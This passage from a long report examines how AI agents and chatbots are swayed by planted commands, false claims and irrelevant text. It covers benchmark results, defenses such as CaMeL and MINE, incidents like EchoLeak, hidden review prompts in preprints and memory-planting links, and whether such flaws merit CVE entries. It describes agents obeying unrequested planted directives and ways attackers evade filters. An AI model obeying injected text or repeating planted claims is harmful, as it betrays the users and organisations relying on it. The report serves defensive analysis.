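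*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (November 2026), the newest of these works, focuses on timing. An agent that acts on a screenshot from a few seconds ago may click on something that has since changed, and an attacker could exploit that delay. The paper proposes NightWatch, a system in which a fast model monitors the screen continuously. It also reviews earlier experiments in which pop-ups, notifications and fake loading pages greatly reduced agents' success.

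### Needed and unneeded instructions in the same file

An agent needs some of the instructions it finds in its surroundings, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring them all. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test of this problem from 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They moved a necessary fact from each request into a file or other output that the agent would normally read, and placed a harmless instruction unrelated to the request beside it.

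One task was to recover records from a damaged database. The explanation of the damage also included a request to save the operating system's kernel version.

The table shows percentages for five of the ten agents. The second column covers only runs in which the agent saw the missing fact, on tasks it had solved with the full request. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Agent | Solved with full request | Solved using the missing fact | Ignored the extra directive | Combined score |
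|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 at the tasks but carried out most of the extra directives. Agents that followed a directive usually did the real task as well, so a test that checked only whether they finished the task would not have detected this. In the database task, Opus 4.7 wrote that it was ignoring the directive because the directive did not come from the user. The fact needed for the task did not come from the user either, so the model must also have judged which text was relevant.

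Agents were least likely to ignore directives that resembled the task. MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of directives unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files, and 50% of those that fitted the task itself. A useful fact beside the directive made agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to carry it out. A line planted by Halvorsen would therefore be more likely to work among accurate valve specifications than on a page of its own.

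The low scores may overstate the danger, because saving a version number is harmless. The same agents might be less likely to follow a directive to send money.

### What the laboratories' own tests cover

Developers publish results for attacks meant to do harm, and these results have improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page that reproduces Anthropic's figures, gives the following attack success rates, in percent. The computer-use figures are for single attempts with extended reasoning.

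| Model | Computer use | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 80.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 55.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did even better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection as the largest improvement in agent safety in its own report on the model.

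Anthropic has since released newer models. Its November report on Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests seem to focus almost entirely on text that contains commands. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* defines the threat as malicious instructions in web pages, documents and advertisements, and its test attacker combines known ways of delivering them. If a false news report led the purchasing assistant to order from Halvorsen, a test of this kind would not record an attack. The laboratories do not seem to publish a comparable figure for false claims. Better resistance to commands may not extend to false claims, since reasoning seemed to protect a small Qwen model mainly from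 commands.

### Separating instructions from data

Most defenses against prompt injection try to keep the model from treating outside text as instructions. One method trains the model to give the operator's instructions the highest priority, the user's the second highest and text from tools the lowest. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* notes that this training provides no formal guarantee that the model will follow that order.

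CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses software around the model to keep the user's request separate from fetched text. One model receives only the request and writes a program to carry it out. For the purchasing assistant, the program might fetch the delivery records, extract each supplier's punctuality, compare the figures and report the result. A separate part of the system handles the fetched text. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and checks rules about where each piece of data may go. A web page can therefore supply values to the program without being able to add steps to it.

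This gives strong guarantees, but someone has to write the rules in advance. Mavali and colleagues consider that infeasible for long terminal tasks, where the agent discovers the necessary steps as it works.

Other defenses clean the text before the agent reads it. Mavali and colleagues tested six defenses on their tasks. Some of the six only mark outside text or add reminders. A strict cleaning method called SIC reduced how often GPT-5.4 mini carried out the extra directive from 65% of runs to 3%, but the model solved only 1% of tasks, down from 36%, because SIC also removed the facts it needed. With Task Shield, which has a model judge whether each instruction serves the user's goal, GPT-5.4 mini carried out the directive in 7% of runs and solved 33% of tasks, but Task Shield did not work as well with two other models.

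### MINE, a filter for relevance

MINE, which Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, describe, makes no attempt to recognize attacks. It keeps the pieces of text that best match the question and each other, and expects planted commands to drop out. The program splits the context into pieces of at least 50 characters, usually a sentence or two, and computes an embedding for each. It then looks for the set of pieces with the highest value of

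−½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 × V

Here, s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen pieces, and V measures how widely the pieces are scattered around that average. The first term rises steeply with s, from about 0.05 when s is 0.3 to about 0.51 when s is 0.8. The second term penalizes a set that includes an outlier, such as a line about shoes among sentences about a building.

Even 30 pieces can form more than a billion sets, so checking every set would take too long. MINE instead gives each piece a weight, adjusts all the weights together over 20 rounds, and keeps the pieces with the highest weights. It keeps five pieces from a short text and 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first.

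The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B in percent. Short contexts came from an existing question set, and long ones averaged about 4,000 words.

| Context and attacker | Accuracy, no defense | Attack success, no defense | Accuracy with MINE | Attack success with MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, five standard attacks | 39.4 | 70.5 | 91.9 | 0.6 |
| Long, five standard attacks | 29.9 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 0.4 |
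| Short, attacker who knows MINE | 13.7 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 4.8 |
| Long, attacker who knows MINE | 2.9 | 98.9 | 65.1 | 23.2 |

The standard attacks are relatively easy for MINE to filter out because they change the subject, for example by asking for a shoe advertisement. When an attacker who knew the method planted two pieces of text on the document's own topic, attack success in long contexts rose to 23.2%. MINE also worked against commands hidden in tools' replies to an agent. It lowered attack success from 98.8% to 0.1% with Qwen3-30B and from 96.5% to 2.1% with Llama-3.1-70B, but Llama's share of responses in a usable format also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

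Phan and colleagues did not design MINE to stop poisoned documents. They point out that, unlike an injected command, a poisoned document leaves the model's task unchanged and alters only the answer, so it is necessarily on topic.

### Why a false claim can get through

Suppose Halvorsen's page contains an instruction for any AI system to e-mail Halvorsen the factory's price limit, and a news page falsely reports that Northgate has lost its export license. The table shows what each defense should do if it works as designed.

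| Defense | Command to e-mail the price limit | False report about the license |
|---|---|---|
| Trained priority | The model ignores it, because a web page has less authority than the buyer | The model may use it, because the buyer asked for an answer based on such pages |
| CaMeL | The program contains no step for sending this e-mail | The report enters the comparison as ordinary data |
| MINE | The line probably drops out, because it has little to do with punctuality | The report probably stays if it links the license to late deliveries, and may even move to the top |

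A command to recommend Halvorsen falls between these cases. It is close to the buyer's question, so MINE might keep it. CaMeL would stop it from adding an action, but the command could still influence the wording or the choice if a model writes the final comparison after reading the page.

A CaMeL-style system could help with false claims if it included provenance checks like those for document stores. For example, it could require the buyer's approval for any order that depends on a claim from the open web, and it would not have to determine whether Northgate still has its license. Purchasing is more regular than the terminal tasks of Mavali and colleagues, so writing such rules in advance may be practical.

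## Cases recorded in deployed systems

People have planted text to influence AI systems that the public uses, including chatbots that search the web, office assistants and the models that some scientists use to review papers. They include criminals, propagandists, academics who wanted good reviews and ordinary companies that wanted more customers. The recorded text nearly always contains a command or a false claim. Outside security researchers' own tests, the evidence that planted text changed a system's answers is much stronger for false claims than for commands.

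### Commands in papers, links and e-mails

In 2025, the news magazine Nikkei Asia found hidden commands in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* describes instructions in white text and tiny print for AI tools to write only a positive review or omit the paper's weaknesses. The authors needed no special access because they controlled the text of their own papers. According to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, one researcher withdrew a paper, while another called the hidden text a defense against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI.

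AI judges followed commands like these in many laboratory tests, but there seems to be no evidence that any of the 17 papers got a better review this way. Academica repeats a remark in *Nature* that it is unclear how often AI reviewers act on such text. The organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later hid their own commands in submitted papers, instructing models to use certain phrases so that the organizers could identify reviewers who had relied on AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the method as effective but reports complaints that it erodes trust. Any reviewer caught this way must have used a model that followed the hidden text.

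Companies have used a similar trick to influence AI assistants' recommendations. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of e-mail traffic and found 50 planted prompts from 31 companies, in fields such as health, finance and law. Many of the links were behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. The request included both a prompt for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves memories could then favor the company in later conversations. Any website owner can create such links with free software.

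The command arrives in the user's own message, so training a model to rank the user above web pages would not stop it. If a buyer at the factory clicked such a button on Halvorsen's website, the assistant would have good reason to treat Halvorsen's request as the buyer's. Microsoft used an invented website to show that an assistant could save such an entry, but its examples of financial ruin and biased advice are hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported attacks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot's protections include a filter for known attacks and a page where users can view and delete saved memories.

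EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider make Copilot leak private data by sending an employee a single e-mail containing commands. The employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for planted commands. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

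The software developer Simon Willison had seen the same kind of attack in about a dozen products. Willison (2025) explains that it requires a system that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft of data. An assistant that knows the factory's price limit and reads Halvorsen's e-mails should therefore be unable to send data to an address that Halvorsen chooses.

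Criminals were also trying planted commands in the second half of 2026. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security firm, Barracuda, had found e-mails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Both firms sell security products. Finding planted text is also much easier than finding out whether a model obeyed it.

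### False claims on web pages

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether chatbots would repeat a false claim by publishing a page on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. According to Germain, quoted in CleanTechnica (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Claude did not. CleanTechnica attributes part of the success to the niche topic.

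Companies publish similar rankings to sell their products. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a study of questions asking for the best product of a given kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. If Halvorsen published a list of the ten best valve suppliers with itself at the top, the list could influence the purchasing assistant without any hidden text.

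Attempts to plant text for AI search tools to cite often fail when the topic is less obscure. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted about a concept they had invented on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Planted posts about an invented concept have no genuine pages to compete with.

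Manipulating AI answers has become a business for advertisers. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health, spammed a Reddit forum to influence AI answers. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), the newspaper 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) reports that AI platforms recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist. Agencies in this trade plant articles, fake reviews and invented experts. They ask the platforms the same question before and after a campaign, and consider the job done when the client's brand appears in the answer. The trade continued after an exposé in March 2026, and the newspaper found that the publicity had made more people aware of it.

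False claims can cost shoppers money. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a November test in which the firm Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as ones impersonating a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% made no comment and 9% warned against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands. The scammers may have built these sites to deceive people and ordinary search engines rather than chatbots, and Podqi did not count how many people were scammed.

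Sometimes the aim is only to make AI systems unreliable. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false stories to these systems. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Even a subject as heavily covered as Trump has gaps that a planted story can fill, since few accurate pages would mention him and rabies together.

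### Competing estimates for Kremlin propaganda

The main dispute over how often chatbots repeat planted claims concerns Russian propaganda, especially the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of the network's English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month, which suggests the articles may be meant more for AI systems than for people.

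NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged that figure after getting 5%. Later audits disagree as widely:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, counted citations of Russian state-linked sources for ISD, a research organization that studies extremism.
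- The think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, used only topics with little or no mainstream news coverage.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe by far the largest audit, with 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from ordinary news.

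| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, ten chatbots | 450 | Repeated a false claim, even if with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, four chatbots | 416 | Confirmed a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, four chatbots | 300 | Cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA, five models | 3,000 | Supported or amplified a planted claim | about 17% |
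| GDI, two models | 256 | Repeated a false or contested claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, five models | nearly 90,000 | Matched a propaganda narrative when asked about one | under 10% |

### How questions and scoring change the rate

The wording of a question can raise the rate at which chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network. No such ban existed, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether the president had banned it and required a yes or no answer, which makes it easier for a model to reject the claim. NewsGuard also wrote a third of its prompts in the role of someone trying to produce misinformation.

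Maristany de las Casas compared three styles of question on the same five topics, with 100 answers for each style. State-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Wording may not explain the whole increase, because the questions also became more specific. The neutral question about refugees was how European states support them, while the most hostile one asked for sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks, a subject few reliable sources would discuss.

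A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites only on narrow topics. Three questions asked about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions taken from NewsGuard led to 14 citations in 160 answers (9%), and five others that closely matched obscure Pravda stories led to 20 in 160 (13%).

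Their averages also combine very different results for each product. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 28 came from Copilot and six from Grok-2. Those 28 were 35% of Copilot's answers to the ten narrow questions. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited Pravda, yet Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Citations are therefore a poor measure of influence. Only four of the 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim, and in many of the others the chatbot called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation.

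The choice of topics cannot explain the whole gap between NewsGuard's result and that of Alyukov and colleagues. In the later study, chatbots confirmed false claims 21 times. Even if all 21 had been answers to the five NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would have been only 13%. Differences in wording, chatbots and scoring probably all contributed. The later test also took place several weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, so a search could by then have found pages debunking the claims.

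The results depend on how answers are scored, most of all in GDI's audit. Mistral Large repeated the contested claim in 71% of its answers but presented it as true in only 48% of those, or 34% of all its answers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it in 70% of its answers and presented it as true in 28% of those, or 20% of all its answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. In the Demos study, about 17% of answers supported the planted claims and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, so counting both groups would raise the rate to about 48%.

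Answers also vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, which it had not. Mistral reported no evidence of a capture in some answers and stated the capture as fact in others.

The share of all chatbot answers that contain propaganda also depends on what users ask, so none of these percentages measures it. Suppose chatbots repeat planted claims in 70% of answers on topics with little coverage and 1% of answers on everything else. If 2% of users' questions are on topics with little coverage, the overall rate is 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.4%. An audit that took half its questions from each group would report 35.5% for the same chatbots.

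Greene and Shapiro found that chatbots matched propaganda even less often on ordinary questions about Ukraine than on questions about the Kremlin's own narratives. In their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they criticize earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining how those were chosen. Their own sample gives a much more precise average, but it is a poor guide to a topic that almost nobody covers. Few independent pages are likely to compare the punctuality of two valve suppliers, so the purchasing assistant's situation on the open web is closer to the data voids in GDI's test.

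### Whether the gaps are deliberate

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain most of the false answers, rather than deliberate manipulation of AI. Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the topic, whereas someone targeting gaps would be expected to focus on topics those media neglect. Ridl, a publication about Russia, considers the study's findings compatible with NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce.

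The two explanations overlap for someone defending a system, because anyone who invents a claim also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered, as happened with the hot-dog page. Claims may also reach a model through its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, so a model might repeat a claim without retrieving it.

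After the Demos study, Mistral said that it took disinformation extremely seriously and was improving its detection. OpenAI said that ChatGPT cites its sources and filters harmful content. Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the search returned one of them for only 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13, although the sample is too small to rule out an effect. NewsGuard had warned that blocking the Pravda sites would leave the same claims available from the sources those sites copy.

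### Unrecorded attacks and irrelevant text

Case reports show that people plant text outside the laboratory, but cannot be used to measure how often this works. Microsoft counted the prompts but did not count the users who clicked on them or the recommendations that changed as a result. Journalists have more reason to write about a test that fooled a chatbot than about one that failed. But a successful attack may go unnoticed and never be reported.

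No recorded case seems to rest on purely irrelevant text. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes the closest one, an experiment with an algebra quiz. The printed page showed five questions, but the file also contained a sixth that only software could read. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved all six correctly, even though they had recognized something odd about the document. The hidden question made no false claim and did not spoil the other answers, so its only effect was extra work. It was also a kind of request, which makes it closer to a planted task than to irrelevant text.

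Attackers have little reason to use irrelevant text, since a command or a false claim gives them more control over the answer. When irrelevant text gets into the context by accident, there is no attacker for a security firm to find, and any error the text causes would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that irrelevant text does no harm in deployed systems.

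## Whether susceptibility to distractors is a security vulnerability

Researchers have described the effects of distractors both as a security vulnerability and as a reliability problem. When a distractor changes an answer, who handles the failure depends on how people classify it. A security team handles a vulnerability and may list it publicly to warn other users, while a reliability problem is left to be improved in the next model.

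### Official definitions

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalog of software flaws, gives each flaw an identifying number. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

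Whether the purchasing assistant has a security vulnerability depends partly on the factory's policy. If the factory has a rule that only its own delivery records may be used to compare suppliers' punctuality, letting a web page reverse the ranking violates that rule. If the factory told the assistant to consider whatever it finds online, Halvorsen's page influenced the ranking in roughly the way the factory allowed. Someone could still argue that an implicit policy forbids a supplier from deciding the comparison, but a written rule would make it much easier to argue that the assistant has a vulnerability.

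Under the same rules, a failure with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The type of technology cannot be the only reason for giving or refusing a CVE number, so "it's just how AI works" is not enough to reject a report. Flaws in products that were never publicly available should not receive numbers. A flaw in an assistant that the factory built for itself would therefore get no number, however serious.

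The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *vulnerability* lists 18 definitions, several of them nearly identical. Some are broader than the CVE definition. A few include weaknesses that an event can trigger by accident, which could cover stray text. One includes any mistake in software that causes unintended behavior. Under that definition, almost any bug would reveal a vulnerability, and so would a canteen menu that changed a model's answer. Many of the definitions also cover an organization's procedures and internal controls, so the weakness need not be in software.

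### How official lists sort commands, poisoned documents and errors

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest ranking in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order.

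The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained its thinking in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, one of its technical directors. Among AI companies, NVIDIA has argued its position in detail in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

| Source | Planted command | Poisoned document | Ordinary wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
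| Vassilev and colleagues | Attack on availability, integrity or privacy | Attack on integrity | Outside the taxonomy |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, ranked first | Vector and embedding weaknesses, ranked ninth | Misinformation, ranked seventh |
| David C | A risk that developers can reduce but not remove | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| NVIDIA | A flaw in the application around the model | Discussed only for training data | A property of models that application design must allow for |

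The term "prompt injection" can cover different attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection, although its documents assert a false answer and contain no command. OWASP has a separate category for retrieval, which includes systems that take in poisoned documents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. A vendor that says it has tested for prompt injection may therefore not have tested for false claims.

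OWASP defines prompt injection very broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition covers input from a legitimate user or an attacker that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Accurate but irrelevant pump figures could meet that definition.

OWASP also treats some ordinary errors as security risks. Its misinformation category covers wrong output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from incidents in public vulnerability databases. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. If the ranking had used incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the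 top ten, while misinformation would have ranked near the top.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' defensive efforts. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks seldom succeeded or if victims seldom noticed them. Prompt injection's first place on the list mainly reflects what practitioners fear.

### Who decides what counts as a reportable flaw

A company's reporting policy considerably influences the CVE catalog. The supplier of a product usually gets the first chance to assign a number, and if it decides that a vulnerability exists, others in the CVE Program should agree. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or does not reply within 72 hours, a supervising organization must decide.

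NVIDIA accepts vulnerability reports about any of its products, but argues that assigning a CVE number to a model is almost always a mistake. It would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a CVE number would help users fix that particular model. The one possible exception it sees is a model that someone deliberately corrupted during training. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group on AI similarly emphasized, while drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, that most problems arise in applications and not in the models.

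Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak fits this approach, since the company treated the problem as a flaw in Copilot and fixed the product. A wrong supplier recommendation would be harder to report this way, because it leaks no data and the same model might give the right answer on the next attempt.

### Three views of where the flaw lies

One view is that the model's susceptibility is itself the flaw. Zhang and colleagues, who studied planted puzzles, call reasoning distraction a "critical vulnerability" and treat it as a special kind of prompt injection that works through the model's reasoning. Their remedy is to train the model to ignore planted tasks.

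On another view, the flaw is in the system that gives the model its powers. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an attacker can trick it into using privileges the attacker lacks. The assistant can place orders in the factory's name, but Halvorsen cannot. If Halvorsen's page gets the assistant to place one, the assistant is the confused deputy, and the factory's mistake was to let a stranger's text determine how the assistant used its authority.

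Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they process both instructions and data as tokens for predicting the next one, and that designers should therefore limit what a model can do after it has been fooled. Karanjai and colleagues apply the same idea to security logs, describing an "inherent confused deputy vulnerability" and recommending several layers of defense with human oversight. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, advises designers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled".

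The confused-deputy view works best when the harm is an unauthorized action. It is less useful when Halvorsen plants a false claim, the assistant repeats it and the buyer places the order. The assistant uses no special privilege, yet the factory ends up with the wrong supplier.

A third view is that susceptibility to distractors is a reliability problem. A different team, also led by a researcher named Zhang, takes this view of the gibberish experiment. They describe irrelevant context as a source of "hidden reliability risk" and want developers to measure its effect on individual questions. They do not regard the risk as minor, since one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action or affect a series of later decisions.

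These two teams disagree less than their words suggest, because they tested different things. One team paired its puzzles with commands to produce an output the attacker wanted, and chose tasks that conflicted directly with the model's real job. No one wrote the other team's gibberish to achieve a goal. For most of the AI judges, the "critical vulnerability" was probably obedience to the commands more than distraction by the puzzles.

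The teams also handled chance differently. In the puzzle study, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model answers correctly without the text and incorrectly with it. Even if the text had no effect, a model that gets a question right 90% of the time would meet this definition in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs of runs. Their tables mostly report accuracy, which avoids this bias, but a report of a single pair of answers is still subject to it. In the gibberish study, Zhang and colleagues corrected their figures for chance.

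### Whether a flaw needs a patch

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, whereas susceptibility to hostile input is common to all models. But the CVE Program tells its members to assign numbers whether or not a fix is available. Its rules also allow for vulnerabilities that appear when circumstances change, such as when faster computers make an encryption method insecure.

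A less noticed rule bears on whether the fault lies in the model or the application. It covers products that are exposed because they rely on another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, a single number covers them all.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database that uses SQL, a language for database commands. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a command into a form, and a careless application passes it to the database, which runs it. The database works as designed, so the fault is in the application. David C considers such comparisons dangerous because an application can send input to an SQL database in a way that prevents it from being treated as a command, and models have no equivalent. If that is right, the vulnerability would seem to be in the model under the CVE rule.

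CaMeL shows that some secure uses exist, because it stops fetched text from adding actions. An application that lets a web page add an action could therefore be at fault for not using a similar design. The closest equivalent for false claims is a provenance check.

David C's judgment dates from December 2025, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5 resist planted commands much better. The remaining risk is therefore smaller, but the evidence for this is a measured success rate, not a guarantee like the one SQL offers.

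The lack of a complete fix limits what is worth reporting. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. If Halvorsen's command gets past a filter after a change of wording, the new wording should not receive its own CVE number. A useful report would describe the damage the command can do once it gets past the filter.

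### Whether a useful model must be open to influence

A model has to use its context to answer from documents, so some susceptibility to distractors is unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack. The SIC filter is an extreme example, since it removed the facts an agent needed along with the planted directives.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of influence than for others. Suppose the delivery records make the odds four to one that Northgate is the better choice. The assistant then finds a news page reporting that Northgate has lost its export license. If such a page is three times as likely to exist when Halvorsen is the better choice, the odds fall to four to three. The probability that Northgate is better falls from 80% to 57%, so a careful reader would also become less sure.

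If Halvorsen planted the page, however, it would exist whichever supplier was better, so it is not evidence and the odds should stay at four to one. The right response depends on who wrote the page, which its wording may not reveal. A model that trusts a plausible report is therefore making a reasonable mistake, and the system could help by recording where the report came from.

Gibberish is equally likely to appear whichever supplier is better, so it should not change the model's estimate of which one is. A command on Halvorsen's page may be some evidence about Halvorsen's honesty, but it gives the model no reason to obey. Models need to use context, but that does not excuse being swayed by gibberish or obeying the command.

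### Comparison with people

People also believe false documents, but the CVE system doesn't list human errors such as a clerk accepting a forged invoice. It seems inconsistent to call the same mistake a vulnerability when a model makes it.

But people and models do not always make the same mistakes. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences reduced the programs' accuracy far more than the human readers'. A human reviewer would not see white text on a white page and, if they found it, would be unlikely to obey it. Many companies also use the same model, so a page that deceives one company's assistant may deceive many others, and an attacker can test the page on a copy of the model without alerting the target.

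The comparison also leaves out that companies guard against forged invoices by requiring a second signature or calling the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. If one forged document is enough to release a payment, an auditor would blame the procedure more than the clerk. Under the NIST definitions that include internal controls, that procedure would be a vulnerability, whether a person or a model read the document. So the comparison with people is a good argument against blaming the model, but it does not rule out a security problem.

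### Keeping ordinary errors out of security reports

If every wrong answer that follows a distractor counted as a vulnerability, security teams would receive far more reports than they could use. A language model makes mistakes on any large set of questions, and a determined person could find text that happens to precede each one. NVIDIA warns that vulnerability entries for models would add noise without helping anyone decide what to do.

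Requiring a security impact rules out many such reports but leaves some doubtful ones. When a CVE member organization cannot decide after a reasonable effort whether an issue is a vulnerability, the CVE Program tells it to assign a number so that people can discuss the issue. That policy suits unusual flaws that arrive a few at a time, but it would work badly for distractors because automated searches like CatAttack can produce hundreds of doubtful cases.

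Five questions would help to sort them:

1. **Can an outsider supply the text?** An outsider is anyone who has no authority over the decision.
2. **Does the text cross a trust boundary?** It does if it influences something its author has no right to influence. Halvorsen may state its own price, but it has no say in Northgate's punctuality record.
3. **Does the text cause more errors than usual?** Repeated runs with and without the text can answer this. If the attacker tried twenty versions, the comparison should allow twenty runs without the text as well.
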